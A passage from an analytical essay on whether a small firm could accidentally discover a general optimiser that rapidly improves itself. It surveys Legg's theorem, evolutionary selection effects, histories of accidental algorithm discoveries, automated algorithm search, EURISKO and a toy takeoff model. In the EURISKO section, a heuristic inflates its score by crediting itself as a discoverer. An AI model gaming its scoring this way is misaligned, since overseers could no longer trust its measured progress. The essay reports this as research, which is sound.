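In July 2026 Byrnes added a note restating his position against a popular account of progress in language models, which holds that many small algorithmic improvements have added up to gains of many orders of magnitude. This is roughly what we would expect if Hanson were right. Byrnes calls the account somewhat misleading. He says that, to the extent that it's true, it reflects features of language models that brain-like AI would not share, particularly their reliance on data and computing. He may be right, but there is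 no brain-like AI yet to compare language models with. He expects one to arrive "probably 5 to 25 years" from 2025, but adds that nobody knows.

### Legg's theorem

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) proves a limit on how simple a general predictor can be, though this may not rule out a simple core. The paper considers programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next symbol. A program *learns to predict* a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The *complexity* of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Any predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of at least about *n*, even with unlimited time, memory and data.

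The proof generates a sequence by running a predictor at each step and writing down the opposite of its guess. Suppose the predictor starts by guessing 0 and then always guesses that the last symbol will repeat. Its first guess is 0, so the first symbol is 1. It then guesses 1, so the second symbol is 0. The resulting sequence, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on for ever, is very simple, yet the predictor gets every symbol wrong.

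For any predictor, a program can generate a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. The program consists of the predictor plus a short instruction to output the opposite of each guess. If the predictor is 1,000 bits long and the instruction is 50, the sequence has a complexity of at most 1,050 bits. So a predictor that can predict every sequence of complexity up to a million bits must itself be nearly a million bits long. Guessing at random doesn't help, because the program can always output the symbol to which the predictor gives the lower probability.

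This theorem is about what a predictor has to contain before it sees any data, but a short program can become very complex by learning. For example, a sequence that repeats the same million random bits for ever has a complexity of about a million bits, yet a short program that looks for repetition can learn it. The program's memory then holds a million bits that its author never wrote. Byrnes's simple core would be a short learner of this kind, and an adult brain is complex largely because of what it has learned.

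Legg also showed that the difficult sequences are extremely slow to compute. A single short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program computes the *n*th symbol in fewer than 2^*n* steps for all *n* beyond some point. After seeing *n* symbols, the predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2^(*n*+1) steps, keeps those whose output matches so far, and copies the prediction of the first one on its list. A sequence it can't learn must therefore reach or exceed the 2^*n* limit again and again. Its hundredth symbol, for instance, might take more than 10^30 steps. There is no obvious reason why wheat prices or delivery routes would be that slow to compute.

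This predictor is about as impractical as Levin's search. After 50 symbols, it may need up to about 5 × 10^30 steps to guess the next one. Legg's argument applies again if predictors have to be fast, because flipping a guess takes almost no time. Every short, fast predictor therefore fails on some sequence that a short, fast program can generate.

How much this matters depends on where the sequences come from. Legg's construction needs a generator that contains something equivalent to the predictor. The weather has no copy of the trader's program, but a rival firm might. If competitors worked out how his program predicts prices, they could profit by making prices do the opposite, so trading is one of the few fields where the construction matters in practice. Even there, it rules out perfect generality, whereas a general optimiser only has to work in most fields.

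Legg also proved a result that slightly favours tinkerers. Beyond a certain complexity, which he put at around 1,000 bits, mathematicians working from a fixed set of axioms can't prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level. He concluded that work on very general predictors would eventually have to become mainly experimental. Theorists would then lose some of their advantage, though experiments might still fail.

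### Evolution and the selection effect

Many writers take evolution's unplanned success as a sign that workable algorithms for intelligence can't be very rare. Shulman and Bostrom found a serious problem with this inference in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). They compared two possibilities. In one, a smooth path leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence. In the other, evolution needs so much luck that only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces it.

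In both cases, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where evolution succeeded, because the planets where it failed have nobody to ask it. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises because the people counting outcomes could not have observed some of them. On this reasoning, someone who started out thinking the two possibilities equally likely would still think so after learning that humans evolved.

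Philosophers disagree about whether that reasoning is right. Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. One of the people created finds she is in room 7.

- Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, she reasons as if she were a random pick from all the people who exist. Everybody is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% are after tails, so she should favour heads by 100 to 1.
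- The *Self-Indication Assumption* adds that her existence favours hypotheses with more people in them. Before she looks at her room number, tails is 100 times as likely, since it creates 100 times as many people. The number then cancels this, and she should think heads and tails equally likely.

Applied to evolution, the Self-Sampling Assumption does not change the odds that intelligence evolves easily. The Self-Indication Assumption favours easy intelligence by a factor of 10^1000, because easy intelligence would produce that many times more observers. Anyone who accepts it should bet ten billion dollars against a cent on easy intelligence, even if all the biological evidence pointed the other way by a trillion trillion to one. Many people find it hard to accept such certainty about biology from an argument that uses so little of it. Shulman and Bostrom did not settle which assumption is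 right, and looked for evidence that would count under the Self-Sampling Assumption.

### Octopuses, crows and hard steps

Convergent evolution, where separate lineages develop the same ability independently, provides some evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. Anyone asking that question must have ancestors that evolved intelligence, but this selection effect doesn't guarantee that other lineages evolved it too. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless developed large central nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also have impressive abilities. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

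If such abilities were extremely hard to evolve from that starting point, they would probably not have evolved several times on one planet. This makes it less likely that the main obstacle lies between a worm's nervous system and a crow's brain, but it could still lie earlier or later. Nervous systems may have needed great luck to evolve, since all these animals inherited theirs from a common ancestor. And only one lineage went from roughly a crow's abilities to a human's, although humans may have prevented others from following by taking over the ecological niche.

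Shulman, in slides on the same subject, lists three possible explanations of the animal evidence. The first is that human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily from a flatworm-like ancestor. The second is that the step from a chimp, crow or octopus to a human is hard. The third is that the ancestor's brain was unusually easy to extend, and humans are here to notice only because it was. If the third is right, a trader starting from ordinary software would be less likely to find an optimiser, because the software might lack whatever made that brain so easy to extend.

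The timing of evolution provides a further clue. Shulman and Bostrom define a *hard step* as one that would take longer on average than the whole time a planet stays habitable, so that most planets never complete it. The chance of completing *n* such steps by a given time rises roughly as the *n*th power of that time. Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years on Earth, and the planet may have had another 1.1 billion left. Among planets where intelligence appears at all, the share where it appears this early is therefore about

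(4.5 / 5.6)^*n*

For seven hard steps this is about 22%, close to the 21% that Hanson calculated in 1998. For a hundred it is about 3 in 10 billion. So human evolution probably did not involve hundreds of hard steps, and the same model suggests at most one in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor. This somewhat supports Byrnes, who also argues that not much can have changed in that time. But the late arrival of humans is also evidence against intelligence being very easy to evolve. If intelligence usually evolved in much less than 4 billion years, few observers would find that their own species had arrived so late.

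A step that takes evolution 50 million years and trillions of animals also counts as easy by this definition, but it can still be far beyond a small team. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that repeating the relevant part of evolution on a computer in one year, by simulating about 10^25 neurons over a billion years of evolution, would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second. The fastest supercomputer in 2012 managed 10^16. Computers have improved a great deal since then, but not by the fifteen orders of magnitude that even the low estimate requires.

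Engineers could avoid some of this computing, but Shulman and Bostrom said nobody knew whether the reduction would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Many of the reductions they had in mind come from aiming at intelligence, for example by giving the evolving programs a series of gradually harder intelligence tests. The trader scores his programs on the price of wheat, so he would miss most of those reductions.

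## What it means to find an algorithm by accident

Evolution is not the only support for premise 2, that people working on narrow goals can reach a general optimiser. Physicists, a military planner and a student of rounding errors have all come up with algorithms that later proved useful in many other fields. People sometimes call such finds accidents, but the word can mean three different things:

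- an *unsought* find, where the finder was aiming at something else;
- an *unrecognised* find, where the finder did not understand what the discovery could do;
- an *outsider's* find, where the finder came from outside the field that the discovery belongs to.

The trader's program is an accident in all three senses. Each kind of accident is fairly common on its own, so premise 2 depends on how often all three have happened together, and for what sort of algorithm.

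### Lucky discoveries in general

Yaqub (2018), in *Serendipity*, sorted unexpected discoveries in science and technology into four types, starting from examples in the sociologist Robert Merton's archives. The types depend on whether the finder had a definite problem in mind and on which problem the find solved.

| What the finder was doing | What the find solved | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
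| Working on a definite problem | That problem, by an unexpected route | Mertonian | Goodyear spent a decade trying to make rubber stand heat, then let rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove |
| Working on a definite problem | A different problem | Walpolian | Investigators of a mustard gas explosion in 1943 saw that soldiers' white blood cell counts had dropped, which led to chemotherapy |
| Exploring | A problem people already had | Bushian | Fahlberg, studying the general properties of sugar, noticed a sweet taste on his hands and found saccharin |
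| Exploring, or doing no research at all | A problem that came up later | Stephanian | Benedictus dropped a flask that shattered but held together, and later turned the idea into safety glass |

The trader's discovery is mainly Walpolian, because he was working on wheat and found a way to plan delivery routes. It is also partly Mertonian, because his forecasts improved too. Yaqub expects such mixtures and says the boundaries are hard to draw in practice.

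None of the four types covers a find that nobody ever recognises. About 500 people heard the lecture at which the chemist William Ramsay passed electricity through his newly discovered gases, but only Georges Claude saw that they could make a commercial light. If Claude had missed the lecture, the neon light might not be among Yaqub's examples. A collection of famous discoveries leaves out unrecognised finds, so nobody can use it to estimate how common they are.

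Yaqub's examples also show that an outsider can still be an expert. Robin Warren noticed bacteria in stomach samples when specialists in stomach disease believed none lived there. He was outside their field, but as a pathologist he examined tissue professionally. Most of the people who found the best-known general-purpose methods were outsiders of this kind.

### Methods that outgrew their first use

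In the early 1950s, a group at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico wanted to know which features of the forces between particles matter most when a substance melts or solidifies. Their computer was too slow to follow every particle's motion. As Gubernatis explains in *Marshall Rosenbluth and the Metropolis algorithm* (2005), they instead sampled possible arrangements of the particles, using a simple rule:

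1. Move one particle a short random distance.
2. If this lowers the energy of the whole system, keep the move.
3. If it raises the energy by Δ*E*, keep the move with probability exp(−Δ*E*/*kT*), where *T* is the temperature and *k* is a physical constant. Otherwise put the particle back.
4. Record the arrangement, even if it hasn't changed, and repeat.

The algorithm accepts a rise in energy of *kT* about 37% of the time, and one of 5*kT* less than 1% of the time. Eventually, each arrangement appears about as often as it would in the real substance.

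This is the Metropolis algorithm, and the people who found it were highly qualified. Edward Teller, a leading nuclear physicist, made the crucial suggestion. Marshall Rosenbluth, his former doctoral student, worked out the method with Arianna Rosenbluth, who had a physics doctorate from Harvard. She also wrote the program. By Marshall Rosenbluth's account, Nicholas Metropolis only provided the computer time.

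They saw some of the method's generality immediately. Their 1953 paper describes "a general method" for any substance made of interacting particles. But Chen notes that all five authors soon moved on to other work, and Gubernatis says none of them ever used the algorithm again. A few years later, other researchers realised that the same rule could sample from most probability distributions, including ones unrelated to physics.

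Statisticians took much longer to adopt it. *Computing Bayes* (2022) credits a 1970 paper by Keith Hastings with making the method general and introducing it to them. *A Short History of Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2008) says that mainstream statisticians did not realise until 1990, 37 years after the original paper, how widely they could use it. The reasons it gives include unfamiliar mathematics and doubts about whether the method was practical.

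The slow computer may have helped. Siegel (2018) says in *Revisiting Two Influential Papers in the History of Computational Physics* that limited computing resources in some sense made the method possible. Gubernatis thinks that with a faster machine Rosenbluth would have simulated the particles' motion directly. This slightly favours premise 2, because a trading firm with a fraction of a second for each decision also has a strong reason to look for shortcuts, and a shortcut may work outside trading.

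The Metropolis algorithm samples options rather than searching for the best one. Slowly lowering the temperature during the run turns it into simulated annealing, which Scott Kirkpatrick, Daniel Gelatt and Mario Vecchi made famous in a 1983 paper. They worked at IBM and wanted better layouts for computer chips, but they recognised how general the method was and also applied it to the travelling salesman problem in the paper. Kirkpatrick was a physicist, so this was partly an outsider's find, but he and his colleagues were looking for an optimisation method and knew they had found one.

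Physicists therefore had nearly all of simulated annealing for thirty years before it became well known. Other methods may also be one small step from much wider use. That makes accidental discovery more plausible, though in this case the step only led from one general-purpose method to another.

George Dantzig's simplex method had a much shorter wait. Dantzig was a mathematician who worked for the US Air Force, and in 1947 he was looking for a way to mechanise the planning of training and supply. Suppose an air force can make four flights a day, at most three of them with large aircraft, and that a large aircraft carries 3 tonnes and a small one 2. On a graph with large flights along one side and small flights up the other, the possible plans form a shape with four corners:

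- no flights, which carry nothing;
- three large flights, which carry 9 tonnes;
- three large flights and one small one, which carry 11 tonnes;
- four small flights, which carry 8 tonnes.

The simplex method starts at one corner and moves to a better neighbouring corner until no neighbour is better. Here it goes from 0 to 9 to 11 tonnes and stops. The same procedure works for any problem with a linear objective and linear limits, however many quantities it has.

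Dantzig wanted a method for planning in general, so he intended much of the method's breadth. He discussed it with the economist Tjalling Koopmans and the mathematician John von Neumann before the end of 1947, and within months others saw that it applied even more widely. But he misjudged its speed. He later recalled that he had at first rejected the idea of walking from corner to corner because it seemed so unpromising. Even an expert may not know that an algorithm is fast until he tries it, and Levin's search falls short of being a useful general optimiser because it is too slow.

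### The case closest to the trader's

In 1970, Seppo Linnainmaa was a student in Helsinki who wanted to know how rounding errors build up during a long calculation. According to *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (Griewank, 2012), the idea for the reverse mode came to him one afternoon in a Copenhagen park. He had studied optimisation at university, but it had not particularly interested him.

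Suppose a computer multiplies *a* = 2 by *b* = 3 to get *u* = 6, then multiplies *u* by *c* = 4 to get 24. Linnainmaa's method works backwards from the answer. Because *c* is 4, an error in *u* is multiplied by 4 in the answer. An error in *a* is multiplied by 3 in *u*, so it is multiplied by 3 × 4 = 12 in the answer, and an error in *b* is multiplied by 2 × 4 = 8. If *a* is too large by 0.001, the answer is too large by 0.012.

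These numbers also show how to change the inputs to raise or lower the answer. They form the gradient that gradient descent needs. Changing one input at a time takes a million and one runs for a million inputs, while the backward pass finds all the effects with a small multiple of the computation of a single run. This method, *reverse-mode differentiation*, makes it practical to train large neural networks, where it is called backpropagation.

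Linnainmaa did not promote it as a way to compute gradients efficiently. *Backstory of Backpropagation* adds that he wrote his thesis in Finnish and never published it, and that his 1976 paper in English did not influence neural-network research. Griewank says there was little response until he telephoned Linnainmaa in the late 1980s. By then backpropagation had become popular, which *Automatic Differentiation* (2015) attributes mainly to a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart and colleagues.

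Linnainmaa found this algorithm without looking for it, and the find went largely unrecognised. He was an outsider to neural-network research, but he was well trained to make the find, since he had studied a great deal of mathematics and was writing a thesis on numerical error.

He was one of several people who found the algorithm. Griewank lists others who reached the same idea from chemical engineering about five years earlier, from electronic circuits, from neural networks and from the design of compilers (programs that translate code for a computer to run). Griewank himself rediscovered it in 1987. If many narrow problems lead to the same algorithm, somebody is much more likely to find it than any one person is.

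That supports premise 2, but only for general-purpose methods. Each rediscovery stayed within its own field until somebody realised that it applied elsewhere and adapted it. Linnainmaa's program for analysing rounding errors, for example, could not have trained neural networks without that work. A general optimiser would need no such adaptation, so its finder's ignorance would offer much less protection. Even so, the trader has to decide to try his program on delivery routes, and later on its own code.

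### From phone keyboards to general abilities

The strongest modern case is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced it in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*, mainly to improve machine translation. For each word in a passage, a transformer calculates how much weight to give the other words. It does this for many words at once, so it runs efficiently on chips that do many calculations in parallel. The researchers also tested it on analysing English grammar and hoped to extend it to images and sound. They expected the method to be widely useful, but the paper doesn't mention general intelligence.

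Next-word prediction, the task that later gave transformers their broad abilities, had an equally modest use. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word in a text, and gradient descent adjusts the model to make the actual next word more likely. In 2015, Blaise Agüera y Arcas's team at Google was using this method for mobile phone keyboards. In an interview with MIT's Poggio Lab, he says he "absolutely did not expect" it to lead to general intelligence, and that he knew nobody at the time who claimed it would. He and almost everyone else thought general intelligence would need some special extra structure.

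He changed his mind in 2021, after late-night conversations with LaMDA, a Google language model. It could write a short working function that was not in its training data, analyse a short poem, and explain why a joke was funny. It could also learn and apply a term he had just defined.

His account is one person's memory, and he has since written a book arguing that intelligence is prediction. He acknowledges that many researchers still deny that such models have general intelligence. But the premise doesn't depend on whether we call them generally intelligent. The models could do many things that few people working on text prediction in 2015 had expected, which is enough to make the find partly unrecognised.

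OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2 reports that the model could translate a little French into English. This surprised the researchers because they had deliberately removed web pages in other languages from its training data, but they found that a small amount of French had slipped through. The 2020 paper on GPT-3 describes a model more than a hundred times larger, which could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt. By then the researchers were deliberately testing for a broad range of abilities, at a company whose stated aim was general AI.

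The keyboard team was not looking for a method as broad as next-word prediction turned out to be, and even specialists failed to recognise its breadth for years. But the discovery did not come from outsiders, since professional machine-learning researchers designed the transformer and scaled it up.

The breadth also took years and a great deal of computing to appear. The largest model in the 2017 paper took about 2 × 10^19 operations to train, roughly a millionth of what GPT-4 needed. Agüera y Arcas says the transformer "doesn't have any magic key in it" and thinks other designs would work in much the same way at a large enough scale, though some use computing more efficiently than others.

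If he is right, a trader who had discovered the transformer in 2016 while tuning his forecasts would have had only a useful forecasting program. A trader today can start with a model that somebody else has trained, which gives him access to much broader abilities. But those abilities come from a company's deliberate work, and he would have to discover by accident whatever is still missing.

### How rare working algorithms are

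All these finders used a good deal of knowledge. The chance of finding a good program by blind luck depends instead on how many of the possible programs are good. Yaqub mentions Wilson Greatbatch, who grabbed the wrong resistor while building a device to record heartbeats and ended up with a pacemaker. But there are vastly more possible programs than resistor values in a box.

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) measured how rare working programs are for some very simple learning tasks. Each program had one part that set up the memory, one that made a prediction from an example, and one that adjusted the memory after receiving the right answer. The lines came from a list of 65 basic operations that people typically learn at school before calculus, such as multiplying a list of numbers by a single number. The list included no ready-made machine-learning techniques.

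Real and colleagues generated programs at random and counted those that beat a standard hand-written method at learning a weighted sum of eight inputs from examples. About 1 in 10 million did. For another task that they also considered trivial, the figure was as low as 1 in a trillion. Their software could test up to 10,000 programs a second on one processor core. At that speed, finding a 1-in-10-million program takes about 17 minutes on average, and a 1-in-a-trillion program just over three years.

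Even these figures overstate the chance of finding an algorithm by accident, because for this measurement the researchers allowed only the operations that a solution needs and fixed the programs at the length of known solutions. They say random search would have found nothing otherwise.

The figures don't give the trader's chances directly. Most of his changes make some sense, so he is much more likely than a random generator to produce a sensible program. But a general optimiser must be far rarer than a program that learns a weighted sum. The experiment mainly shows that random generation is hopeless for anything complicated, and that any chance the trader has comes from his knowledge and tools.

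### Why searching with a score is different

Real and colleagues had much more success with simulated evolution. They kept a population of programs, repeatedly picked a few at random, copied the best of those with a small change, and removed the oldest program in the population. On the weighted sum, this method was about five times as efficient as random search, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder.

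Suppose a program is so rare that only 1 in 2^40, or about a trillion, random attempts would produce it. If people can build it in four stages, and each stage takes about 2^10 attempts and improves the score, a search that keeps its partial successes needs only about

4 × 1,024 = 4,096

attempts. If the first three stages don't improve the score, as with an optimiser whose parts work only as a complete set, the search is back to about a trillion.

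The choice of score also affects how general the result is. In one experiment, researchers generated data from small neural networks and used evolution to search for programs that could predict it. When they scored the programs on a single network's data, the winning program had the right numbers written into its code. When they used as many as 100 different networks, no fixed set of numbers worked for all of them, and evolution produced a program that learned the numbers by backpropagation.

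The trader's score seems much closer to the single-network case. If he scores programs only on past wheat prices, a program that exploits some peculiarity of wheat will do at least as well as one that can learn anything. A firm that trades in a hundred markets would favour more general forecasters, but the ability to do other tasks, such as drawing up a hospital roster, would not raise a program's score.

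In a larger experiment, Real and colleagues let evolution start from empty programs and use nearly all the operations, with 10,000 worker processes running at once. The programs had to tell apart pairs of image types, such as two kinds of animal or vehicle. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved program beat a simple hand-designed neural network on new pairs. The best program reached 84.1% accuracy on the final test, compared with 82.2% for the network. It had acquired several techniques that people already used, including adding noise to the data and summing the weights from successive training steps.

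If that experiment ran for the study's usual five days, each run used about 137 years of processor time. The experiment produced a competent but fairly old-fashioned learning method, and its list of operations could not represent some techniques that the best image systems of 2020 relied on. A six-person firm could afford a search of this size today, but it would have to set one up on purpose.

The search was deliberate, but the researchers didn't recognise some of what it found. They had to remove pieces of the evolved programs to find out what they did. When they switched to a task with ten types of image, 24 of 30 runs developed the same odd way of setting the size of each learning step, and none of the 30 comparison runs did. Real and colleagues say they don't know why.

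Machine-made learning rules have since become more competitive. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program (an *agent*) learns from rewards by trial and error. People normally write the rule that tells an agent how to adjust itself after each experience. In this study, a second neural network supplied the rule:

1. The network starts with random settings, so at first its rule is useless.
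2. A large population of agents learns by this rule, each in its own environment.
3. The researchers' software calculates how changing the network would have made the agents perform better, and adjusts it accordingly.
4. The process repeats until the rule is good enough to train new agents.

The first version learned from 57 Atari games and worked well on two other sets of environments. A second version learned from all three sets, a total of 103 environments. Oh and colleagues report that their rules also performed well on games that neither version was trained on, such as NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The rules matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks, and they improved as the researchers added more varied environments. In 2020, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* had already described a rule learned on toy problems that carried over to Atari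 games, so the advance was gradual.

There may be a lot of room for further improvement. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang et al., 2025) points out that people often borrow methods for reinforcement learning from other kinds of machine learning, though these don't suit it very well. A rule that beats human designs in such a field is impressive, but people still have to build each environment and decide what to reward, so it remains a general-purpose method.

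These searches make premise 2 more plausible in one respect. Both teams released their code, so a trader who cares only about wheat could use it to look for a better learning rule. If he then found a general optimiser, he would not have been looking for one and probably would not recognise it, but the discovery would owe much less to luck than the wheat story suggests, because he would be running a tool that specialists built to discover learning algorithms. Those specialists would also have had ample opportunity to find the same thing first.

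### Which kinds of accident have precedents

The table shows how far each find was an accident in each of the three ways.

| Find | Unsought? | Unrecognised? | An outsider's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex method, 1947 | No | Only its speed | No |
| Metropolis algorithm, 1953 | Yes | Outside physics | Outside statistics, but expert in physics |
| Reverse-mode differentiation, 1970 | Yes | Largely, for over 15 years | Outside neural networks, but trained in numerical methods |
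| Simulated annealing, 1983 | No | No | Partly |
| Breadth of next-word prediction | At first | Yes, for years | No |
| Machine-discovered learning rules | No | Partly, in how they work | No |

Unsought finds by experts are common enough that another would not be surprising. There are also good precedents for finds that were both unsought and unrecognised, and reverse-mode differentiation is the clearest. Under a generous definition of an outsider, it was also found by one. Although it was a general-purpose method, it had no effect outside its first field until other people applied it.

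Far fewer accidental discoveries are known for systems that themselves have broad abilities. Specialists worked on next-word prediction for years with a narrow aim, without seeing that it would lead to such systems. No outsider is known to have produced one unintentionally, and none is known to have gained its broad abilities within a few days on a small firm's computers.

A trading firm has helped to produce a broad AI system. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer in 2023. But its founder set it up to pursue general AI, and the traders became specialists, hiring researchers and using large numbers of specialised chips. Finding a general optimiser by luck would require that it is still only a small step from today's tools, one that a single person could take by chance, and that the specialists who use those tools every day have missed it.

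## Whether a newly found optimiser would improve itself

Suppose the trader takes that small step by chance, and his new program beats specialised software on routes, rosters and chip layouts. The danger then depends on premise 3, that such a program would quickly improve itself once running. If the premise is true, people might not notice anything until Monday. Otherwise, the firm has a very valuable piece of software, and other people will have time to find out what it can do.

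### When gains grow and when they fade

Say the program works on its own code in rounds. The first round makes it 10% faster, and after that each round's percentage gain is *k* times the last one:

next gain = *k* × last gain

If *k* is 0.8, the gains are 10%, 8%, 6.4% and so on. If *k* is 1.2, they are 10%, 12%, 14.4% and so on. The table gives the program's speed as a multiple of its original speed.

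| *k* | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.54 | 1.62 | 1.63 |
| 1 | 2.59 | 6.73 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 9.53 | About 86,000 | No limit |

The first round is the same in every row, so an impressive first improvement is hardly any evidence of a runaway process. A faster program also finishes each round sooner. If the first round takes an hour and the length of a round depends only on the program's speed, then no round takes less than about 37 minutes when *k* is 0.8, while the twenty-first round takes about 0.04 seconds when *k* is 1.2.

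*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a similar condition for recursive self-improvement. Each system has to help build the next one, which must be able to achieve similar gains with fewer resources, or bigger gains with the same resources. In practice *k* won't stay fixed. Easy improvements tend to come first, which lowers *k*, and a new idea may raise it again.

### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built the best-known early program that worked on its own methods. His first program, AM, looked for new mathematical concepts by making small changes to the short pieces of code that defined existing ones. It did well for a while and then made fewer discoveries, apparently because it could not find new *heuristics*, or rules of thumb, for the fields it had opened up. Lenat (1983) describes a successor, EURISKO, that was meant to find them. EURISKO stored heuristics in the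 same format as everything else, so it could apply its heuristics to each other.

EURISKO's most famous success was in the war game Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which players spent a trillion credits on a fleet of futuristic ships. Each ship had about 50 features to set, and a fleet could have up to 100 different ships.

1. Lenat entered the rules of the game as 146 concepts, along with a sensible starting fleet of twenty large ships.
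2. EURISKO varied the fleet and simulated battles, which took between 2 and 30 minutes each.
3. It compared the winning fleet with the losing one and wrote several general rules, any of which would have favoured the winner.
4. It tested these rules against earlier battles, and if more than one survived, against new fleets built to tell them apart.
5. The surviving rules then limited which changes it tried next.

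EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the enemy's 20 very large ships sank about 15 of EURISKO's in the first exchange and lost about 5 of their own. By the fifth exchange, the enemy had no ships left. The fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a different fleet.

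Many of the winning ideas exploited loopholes. For example, a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so the first such hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

Lenat steered the program a good deal. It ran for 1,300 hours, and every 12 hours or so he went through the results, removing heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding the ones he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%, and thought neither could have won alone. The trader's program would have nobody to steer it over the weekend.

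EURISKO was much worse at improving itself than at designing fleets. Lenat had put its control code in a form it could edit, but he reports that its edits to that code always caused bugs. Elsewhere it occasionally improved its code by replacing one equality test with a faster one, but most of these replacements were also bugs. He compared large programs to organisms, in which a random change is far more likely to break something than to produce something new and useful.

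One new heuristic in Lenat's EURISKO program quickly reached almost the highest possible score. Lenat eventually found that whenever EURISKO produced a promising conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. EURISKO could have tampered with any safeguard in the code it could edit, so he moved a small part of the program to a protected level that it couldn't change. A self-improving program that can edit its own scoring may raise its score without getting better at anything else.

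### Why it stalled

Lenat's explanation starts with AM. Useful mathematical concepts have short definitions in Lisp, the programming language he used, so a small change to one definition often produced another useful concept. As AM built on its own results, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same kinds of change mostly produced rubbish. AM's own progress therefore lowered *k* in the recurrence.

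Heuristics had this problem from the start, because many of them contained more than a page of code. To address it, Lenat split each heuristic into many small labelled parts. As the average part shrank from 60 lines to 3, useful results became common again. But the system kept needing new labels, about one for every seven new heuristics. In 500 hours of work on mathematics, EURISKO considered about a thousand new concepts and found 11 valuable heuristics, none of them both powerful and specific to mathematics.

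Lenat and John Seely Brown developed this account in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984). It is plausible, but hardly anyone tested it. Dietterich, a computer scientist, called AM a methodological failure for AI because nobody had run follow-up experiments on why it succeeded and failed. Haase notes in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM had made super-intelligent machines seem close, but no generation of automated mathematicians appeared.

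EURISKO also included some very general methods, such as hill climbing (repeatedly moving to a better neighbouring option). They had low scores because few of them had ever led to anything useful, and Lenat found it more efficient to write a specific heuristic for each new situation. These methods applied widely but weren't efficient enough to count as general optimisers, so EURISKO's failure is only weak evidence about what a general optimiser could do to its own code.

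### The bootstrap fallacy

By 2007, when J. Storrs Hall published *Self-improving AI*, many researchers had drawn a broader lesson from such failures. They called the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall agreed that every learning program so far had stopped improving at a disappointing level, but he doubted that this had to be true of all possible programs.

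He considered arguments for and against self-improvement. Chimpanzees learn a lot but will never build even a chimp-level AI, and individual humans don't improve themselves exponentially. On the other hand, evolution also searches and builds on what it finds. If growing complexity always stopped such a search, as it stopped AM, life should have stalled at single cells.

Hall found the example of science most persuasive. Individual scientists have limited memories, get set in their ways and die, but the scientific community has no obvious limit on what it can learn. If engineers can build one human-level AI, they can build a community of them. He suggested that the threshold for unlimited self-improvement may lie just above the average human mind, at about the level of a research scientist.

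That is a high bar for the trader's program, and even clearing it may not be enough. *From Grind to Grasp* cites work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research effort has risen across many industries while research productivity has fallen. Science may have kept up its pace largely because more people joined it. The trader's program would have only the same few computers all weekend.

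Hall expected any takeoff to be slower than people feared, partly because early versions of an AI would be incomplete and full of bugs. He also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers. Programming is now one of the things AI systems do best, so one of his reasons for expecting a slow takeoff no longer holds.

### A toy model with sudden jumps

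People who expect a sudden takeoff often argue that a better optimiser is also better at searching for optimisers. *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, by the blogger niplav, turns this argument into a simulation. Each point on a grid represents an algorithm, and the point's height represents the algorithm's intelligence. The program starts at a random point. At each step it moves to a higher neighbour if there is one, then checks every point in a box around it and moves to the highest. A more intelligent program searches a larger box. In the published code, doubling the program's intelligence lets it check about four times as many points. Its intelligence also rises by 0.1% per step from outside causes, such as better hardware.

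Self-improvement can stall for long periods and then jump. A program on a small peak stays there while outside growth slowly widens the area it can search. When a much higher peak comes within range, the program moves there in a single step. From there it can search a far larger area, so a second jump may follow. Nine of the 14 runs had at least one jump after the first step. In one of them, a jump made the program about 16 times as intelligent.

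Several assumptions help to produce these jumps. Checking a point uses no resources and never gives a wrong answer, however many points the box contains, and moving there uses no resources either. In practice, the trader would need long tests to find out whether a new optimiser was better than the old one. The heights come from a method for drawing artificial mountain ranges, so good algorithms tend to be close to other good ones and hardly any are useless, whereas the random-generation experiments with simple learning tasks showed that nearly all real programs are useless.

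A run of rapid gains can also stop as suddenly as it starts. In one case the program's intelligence went from about 11 to 79, 173 and 246 in three steps, then rose only with the outside growth. The author acknowledged most of these weaknesses and later commented that they no longer really endorsed the post. The model shows that jumps are possible when search ability feeds back into search, but we can't use it to determine whether the real space of algorithms has the right shape for them.

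### Two systems from 2025

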